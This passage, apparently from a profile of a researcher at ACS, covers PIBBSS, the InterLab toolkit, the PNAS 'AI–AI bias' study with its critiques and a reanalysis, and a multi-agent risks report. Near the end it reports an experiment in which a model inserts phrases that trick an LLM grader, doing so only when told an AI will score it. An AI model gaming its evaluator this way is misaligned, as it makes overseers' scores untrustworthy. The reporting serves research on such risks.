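This argument does not depend on how gradually AI improves, so it still applies even if Kulveit is wrong about continuity. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's most urgent concern, that developers cannot yet build an AGI that leaves anyone alive. If he is right, they have a clear enough first goal, even if the rest is unclear.

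### PIBBSS

From the start, ACS had close ties to PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), which supports research on what natural and artificial intelligence have in common. Kulveit says that Nora Ammann, TJ Jha and Anna Gajdova founded PIBBSS. The ACS announcement includes thanks to Ammann and Jha for comments.

Ammann worked half-time at ACS as a research manager and researcher while developing PIBBSS, then moved more towards PIBBSS and remained a research affiliate at ACS. The Foresight Institute's *Nora Ammann*, a short first-person biography, lists the same two affiliations. Ammann's interests listed there include the "thick" interface between governance and the technical side of alignment, which is close to ACS's original theme.

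Kulveit described ACS and PIBBSS as similar in taste but different in scope and format. ACS concentrates on questions where physics, mathematics, complex systems or machine learning can help. PIBBSS is broader, and supported Gabriel Weil's work on suing AI labs for the risks they create, which Kulveit said ACS would not have taken on. ACS was meant to be a place where most people work as their main job, while PIBBSS began with a fellowship that people completed before moving elsewhere. In 2022, PIBBSS ran a 12-week programme with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. It later added longer placements, which made the difference in format smaller.

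According to PIBBSS, some of its former fellows went on to work at ACS. In 2023, the nonprofit Epistea received grants for both groups. By 2025, PIBBSS had its own organization, Principles of Intelligence, to receive its money. Gavenčiak's documented connection to PIBBSS is through ACS, with no separate role as a mentor or speaker on record.

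## What has Gavenčiak produced at ACS, and what is the role there now?

Gavenčiak is a researcher at ACS whose published work there is mostly about how LLMs behave towards each other and towards people. In December 2025, the Center for Theoretical Studies' *Natural and artificial intelligence* page listed six contributors to this research: Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel, Nora Ammann, Marek Hudík and Kulveit, the coordinator. The page gives no one but Kulveit a title, so it does not show whether Gavenčiak still has the central role described in the 2022 announcement.

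The six study advanced AI systems, how these systems interact with each other and with humans, and models of AI risk. They draw on machine learning, information theory, ecology and complex network theory, among other fields. They also use active inference, a theory in which an agent perceives and acts to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and observations.

While working as an independent researcher, Gavenčiak listed AI alignment, value learning, game theory, statistical physics, machine learning and existential risk as interests. Statistical physics explains how the many small parts of a gas or a magnet produce its overall behaviour, so it suits a group that studies agents made of other agents.

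### InterLab

In 2023 Gavenčiak and Böhm, who had also worked on Rain, released InterLab, a Python toolkit for experiments in which LLMs interact. The ACS page for InterLab lists Gavenčiak's address for questions.

Participants in an InterLab experiment are called actors. An actor can be an LLM or a person typing into a web page. It can have a memory of what has happened so far, and it chooses an action when the program queries it. For debugging, a researcher can also take the language model's place and answer the prompts it would have received.

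InterLab's recommended starting example is a negotiation over a car, and another ready-made experiment has two LLMs interact on behalf of their users. A program that runs a negotiation has to detect when somebody has made or accepted an offer, which is hard to do reliably from free text. InterLab can therefore prompt a model for an action in a fixed format, which in a car sale might be a message, a price and a yes or no to the latest offer. It checks that the reply fits the format and can prompt the model again if it doesn't. A researcher could then run the same sale many times, change only the model that plays the buyer, and compare the prices.

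InterLab logs all this as a tree. In a car sale, the whole negotiation could be the top entry, with the turns below it and the LLM calls below those. A log browser shows the tree while the experiment is running. If the buyer offers far too much, the researcher can open that turn and check what input the model received. The log also shows which parts of a prompt came from a fixed template and which the program filled in.

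The developers suspected that requiring a fixed format might change an LLM's answer. If it did, they planned to let the model answer freely and then extract the decision with a second, independent request. They also planned actors with several "subagents", an idea close to ACS's interest in hierarchical agency.

InterLab seems to have remained mainly an in-house tool. In a later version, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group added environments that actors can only partly observe and moved the logging into a separate package, but still called the software a beta. After more than a year without changes, the code repository had 20 stars and three forks.

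### Do LLMs prefer what LLMs describe?

In *AI–AI bias*, published in *PNAS* in July 2025, Laurito, Davis and colleagues used InterLab to study whether LLMs that make choices for people are more likely to recommend something if an LLM wrote the description. Gavenčiak is the fourth of six authors.

The design comes from research on discrimination in hiring. In a Swedish experiment, researchers sent employers identical applications under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names. Laurito and colleagues kept the item the same and changed who described it. They used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a human-written description. Five LLMs then wrote their own descriptions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B.

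For the products, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features, and the LLMs wrote from that list without seeing the original. For the papers, the LLMs received the full text without the abstract. Their abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones until the researchers asked for a similar length. For the films, the LLMs received only the title and year and had to recall the plot from memory. The human and LLM film summaries may therefore differ in content as well as style, which makes this the least controlled of the comparisons.

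The same five LLMs then chose between the two descriptions in each pair. They had to recommend a product, pick a paper for a literature review or recommend a film to buy, and were not told who had written each description. Each model answered in free text, and a second request extracted the choice, as the InterLab developers had proposed.

Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written the descriptions. This tested whether LLMs write better descriptions, in which case people should prefer them too. Laurito and colleagues therefore counted LLMs' preference for LLM text as bias only to the extent that it exceeded people's.

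| Item and writer | LLMs choosing the LLM text | People choosing the LLM text |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The product result is by far the strongest. People preferred the human descriptions and LLMs preferred GPT-4's by a wide margin, so better writing is an unlikely explanation unless LLMs detect a quality that people miss. For papers and films, people also leaned towards GPT-4's text, but less than LLMs did, by 17 and 12 percentage points. With six judges per type of item, gaps of that size are suggestive at best. The researchers called the human test preliminary.

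### The habit of picking the first option

Some LLMs tend to choose whichever option comes first. GPT-4 chose the first option in 73% of its valid choices between film summaries, and Llama did in 73% of its choices between products. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this tendency cannot favour either writer overall, but it can hide a preference for one of them.

Suppose a model picks the first item in 80% of cases regardless of content, and picks the LLM text in 90% of the rest. The LLM text comes first half the time, so those picks contribute 40 percentage points, and the remaining 20% of cases contribute 18. The total is 58%, which looks like a slight preference even though the model chose the LLM text 90% of the time when content mattered.

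This example already appeared in the 2024 preprint *AI AI Bias*, by Laurito, Davis and colleagues. The preprint did not include films, and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote descriptions. GPT-4 chose GPT-4's product text in 87–88% of valid choices, depending on the prompt used to write it, while human judges chose it in 28%. For paper abstracts, the figures were 77% and 60%. The human percentages count "no preference" answers in the total. Excluding those answers would raise them to about 30% and 65%, which barely changes the gap for products but reduces the gap for abstracts to 12 points. The researchers concluded that there was discrimination for products but called the result for papers inconclusive.

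The preprint marks Laurito, Davis, Grietzer and Kulveit as equal contributors, but not Gavenčiak or Böhm.

### What the bias could do

Laurito and colleagues described two ways the bias could harm people. If companies use LLMs to sort through applications, offers or proposals, anyone who writes without an LLM may lose out. People would also, in effect, have to pay for a good LLM to get a fair hearing, and those who could not afford one would fall further behind.

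In the other, more speculative scenario, LLM agents trade on their own account, and only they and the companies that own them can use the best models. If the agents favour each other's offers, they might gradually do less business with humans. This is a concrete version of ACS's worry about what an ecosystem of AI systems would select for.

Economists disagree about whether such a bias would last. Gary Becker argued that under perfect competition the effect of biased employers disappears over time. In later models with less perfect markets, it can persist, and a small disadvantage can build up if losing one opportunity makes it harder to get the next. The experiments cannot settle this, because they measure single choices between two descriptions of the same thing. A real buyer usually compares different products at different prices, and the description may matter much less.

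### Yu's criticism

In September 2025, *PNAS* published a letter about the study, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025). Yu praised the experiments but questioned whether they show discrimination based on identity. The LLMs were not told who wrote each description, so they may prefer a certain style. Yu also suggested a comparison with expert writing, because some of the human texts, especially those by amateurs, might be less polished. If LLMs have learned to prefer effective communication, it is unclear whether the remedy is to correct their choices or to give more people access to LLMs.

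In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), with Gavenčiak as third of six authors, wrote that most of the human texts were not amateur work, since online sellers often hire professionals and academics put a lot of effort into abstracts. They added that the human judges were there to check for better writing. If LLM descriptions are "effective" only with other LLMs, they argued, this is the danger they set out to study.

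They largely accepted Yu's alternative on identity, that an LLM may react to a style typical of LLMs and then rate the product more highly, a "halo effect". They still considered this a mistake, because an advertisement's style is poor evidence about the product, and a human seller loses the sale whichever explanation is right.

The reply is convincing on identity, since the harm does not depend on whether an LLM recognises the writer. It is less convincing on quality, because the fact that sellers often hire professionals does not show who wrote these 109 descriptions, and the argument still depends on a handful of research assistants who were not spending their own money. In the preprint, the researchers had conceded that LLMs might be "superhuman" shoppers, though they thought bias was more likely.

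### Do models prefer their own writing?

The preprint's subtitle was *Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content*. *AIs Favoring AIs*, a 2024 workshop poster by Laurito, Davis and colleagues, used the same phrase. "Their own" can mean text by LLMs in general or by the specific model making the choice. The *PNAS* title refers only to communications generated by LLMs.

In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (October 2026), Żatuchin used the same data to test the narrower claim that a model prefers its own text, and detected no such preference. Żatuchin rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices in the original study's public repository, and all 75 combinations of writer, chooser and item type matched the published figures. The reanalysis cites Laurito, Davis and Gavenčiak for this repository, which suggests that Gavenčiak worked on the study's code.

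It is not enough to observe that GPT-4 often chooses GPT-4's text, because all the other models often choose it too. Żatuchin therefore split the share y of choices that went to the LLM text into separate parts:

y = μ + a + b + γs + e

μ is the overall average, a is how attractive the writer's text is to every model, b is how strongly the chooser favours LLM text in general, and e is noise. s is 1 if the writer and chooser are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is a model's extra preference for its own text. Because the same five models are both writers and choosers, γ is the average of the five own-model results minus the average of the other twenty.

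For products, the two averages are 78.8% and 77.5%, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. To test whether this was chance, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of assigning each writer a chooser to count as its "own". Twenty-nine of them gave a difference at least as large, so chance could explain it. The difference was −1.0 points for papers and +5.4 for films. Across all three categories it was +1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to +4.6, and 17 of the 120 pairings gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.14).

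The films are the most borderline case, with only eight pairings doing as well. A standard regression that treats each choice as separate evidence gives a highly significant film effect. Żatuchin rejected this reading because the results vary far more than the number of choices would suggest. For example, when GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries, it chose them 54%, 66% or 70% of the time in different runs of the same test.

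The position of the descriptions also matters a great deal. Llama chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 63% of the time, but 83% of the time once Żatuchin removed the pairs in which it had just chosen by position. In the four cases where the records allow a check, the position effect did not create or hide an overall preference for a model's own text.

The test would have had a 97% chance of detecting an own-text preference of five points in the combined data, but it could easily have missed a preference of two or three points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and disclosed that the question is relevant to its business, but anyone can recompute the numbers.

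The main finding of the *PNAS* study stands. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, between 77% and 95% of the time. But the models probably share a taste rather than each recognising and rewarding its own prose. If so, a seller doesn't need to know which model the buyer uses, because text from one good LLM works on all of them, and the disadvantage falls on people who use none. The "tax" is then easier to pay, since any of several companies could supply the writing, but a human writer cannot escape the bias by finding a different AI buyer.

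The models' shared preference does not settle the dispute with Yu, because all five might have picked up the same arbitrary preference for LLM style, or they might all respond to something useful in the text. Only the comparison with people helps distinguish these explanations.

The reanalysis also doesn't show that models never favour their own work, because it covers only five models from 2024 or earlier and one kind of choice. According to the University of Maryland's Smith School (2026), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found that LLMs used in hiring may prefer résumés written by the same model. In another study that Żatuchin cites, eight of 20 models favoured their own answers over others of equal quality, and nine favoured the others.

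### Risks from many agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers what can go wrong when many advanced AI agents act in the same world. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the report, which lists its 44 authors in groups ordered roughly by contribution. Gavenčiak and Kulveit are among the 12 "major contributors", below the lead author and six organisers. With so many authors, being listed does not mean endorsing every claim.

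Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. Agents may fail to coordinate even though they have the same goal, end up in conflict because their goals differ, or cooperate when people want them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high. Aligning every agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users want different things. ACS had made a similar point in its writing about alignment interfaces.

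One of the report's experiments shows how agents with the same goal can fail. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, then had them try to make way for an ambulance coming up behind them on a simulated two-lane road. Under the American rules, drivers move right, and under the Indian rules they move left. The two blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each rule works well if everyone follows it, so testing either model only with copies of itself could miss the problem. The simulation was very simple, with text descriptions of the road and a short list of possible moves, so it is weak evidence of how often real cars would fail this way.

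In another experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model on texts mentioning that certain phrases can trick LLMs. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible on a scale from 0 to 10. When told that an LLM would score the reviews, the model included such a phrase and received a score of 1,000 about 4% of the time. It never included one when told that a human would score them. Further training that used the tricked LLM's scores as the reward quickly made the attempts more common.

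The part of the report closest to ACS's original programme concerns "emergent agency", the possibility that harmless systems together acquire abilities or goals that none of them has alone. Hammond and colleagues recommend experiments to look for this, theories of when it happens, and ways to monitor and intervene on such collective agents.
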